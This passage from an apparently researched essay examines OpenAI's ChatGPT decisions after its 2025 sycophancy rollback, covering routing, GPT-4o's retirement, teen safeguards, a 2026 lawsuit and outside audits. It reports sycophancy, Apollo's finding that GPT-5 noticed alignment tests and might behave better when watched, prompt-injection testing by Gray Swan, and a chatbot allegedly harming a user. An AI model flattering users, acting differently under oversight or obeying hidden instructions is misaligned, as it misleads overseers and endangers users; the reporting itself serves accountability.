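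OpenAI has continued to learn from what users like. GPT-5 includes a router, a program that decides whether the fast model or the reasoning model answers a question. OpenAI trains it partly on how often users prefer a reply, when they switch models, and measured correctness. In January 2026, the company also shortened the time GPT-5.2's reasoning version spent on some answers because users preferred faster ones. These changes don't mean OpenAI repeated the mistake of April 2025, because neither rewards a model for telling people they are right.

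### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That figure understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could use it, because free users no longer had the choice. It also amounts to hundreds of thousands of people, given ChatGPT's size.

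OpenAI's main reasons for retiring GPT-4o were low use and improvements in its newer models. It gave up little by then, so the decision doesn't show whether its priorities had changed. Removing the model on safety grounds in August 2025, and keeping it off sale despite subscribers' complaints, would have been much stronger evidence of a change. The company also continued to offer GPT-4o to outside developers, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. It presumably didn't consider the model too dangerous to sell, although developers with products built on it have good reason to want it to stay available.

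### Protection for teenagers and choice for adults

OpenAI has adopted some safeguards that probably reduce how much people use ChatGPT. In October 2025 it added a section to the Model Spec called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages replies that could isolate people or make them emotionally dependent on the chatbot. It gave the section the highest level of authority, so users can't switch it off. In December it added principles for how the model should treat users under 18, such as by encouraging teenagers at risk to turn to parents and other trusted adults.

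By May 2026, OpenAI was also predicting which users were under 18 and applying stricter limits on sexual and gory content to them. The Astra system card describes parental controls and break reminders for teenagers. OpenAI also trained Astra not to engage in romantic role-play with users it believes are under 18. These measures can fail if the system misclassifies a teenager as an adult. A company that only wanted more hours of use would not choose them, though it might accept them to avoid something worse. OpenAI introduced both sets of principles after the Raines sued.

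The company has been more willing to give adults what they ask for. In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, citing a principle that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults". Erotica might attract subscribers, but people who sincerely believe in adult choice would also allow it. In May 2026 OpenAI still had a safeguard meant to block graphic erotic content in ChatGPT. The delay may reflect caution about safety or the difficulty of verifying ages.

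### A case from after the reforms

Most of the deaths in the best-known lawsuits happened before OpenAI had finished these changes. Charbel Habib's complaint over the death of his son Mathias concerns conversations from spring 2026, a year after the rollback. Bernard and Hendrix list it among the suits filed on 14 October 2026. Habib told KQED that ChatGPT had led Mathias to believe that someone with his character was "going to suffer".

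OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT by then, so Mathias was almost certainly talking to a newer model. GPT-5.3 Instant came out on 3 March, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) announced a new default model on 5 May. If he used the default in March or April, it was probably GPT-5.3 Instant, which OpenAI had launched despite its lower self-harm scores. His account records should show which model he used.

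If the records confirm this, Habib's lawyers would have good reason to ask who approved that launch and how they interpreted the test results. The answers could help test the override claim more directly than anything known about GPT-4o, because this time OpenAI had measured the risk beforehand. They would not show that the model caused Mathias's death, because an average decline of under three percentage points on a difficult test is very weak evidence about one person's conversations.

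### Has anyone outside OpenAI checked?

Outside organisations have tested some of OpenAI's newer models, but mostly for other dangers. Apollo Research tested GPT-5 for deception. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that the model recognised in 14 percent of samples that someone was testing its alignment, so Apollo could not rule out that GPT-5 behaves better in tests than in real use. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's own safety scores. Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, tested whether hidden instructions in documents and websites could hijack Astra.

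No outside body appears to have examined how OpenAI approves updates to ChatGPT. The clinicians who helped OpenAI improve ChatGPT's replies in October 2025 worked on the company's project and did not audit its decisions. An auditor would need to see the updates that failed a behaviour review as well as those that passed, and to learn what the people who approved each launch knew about its test results.
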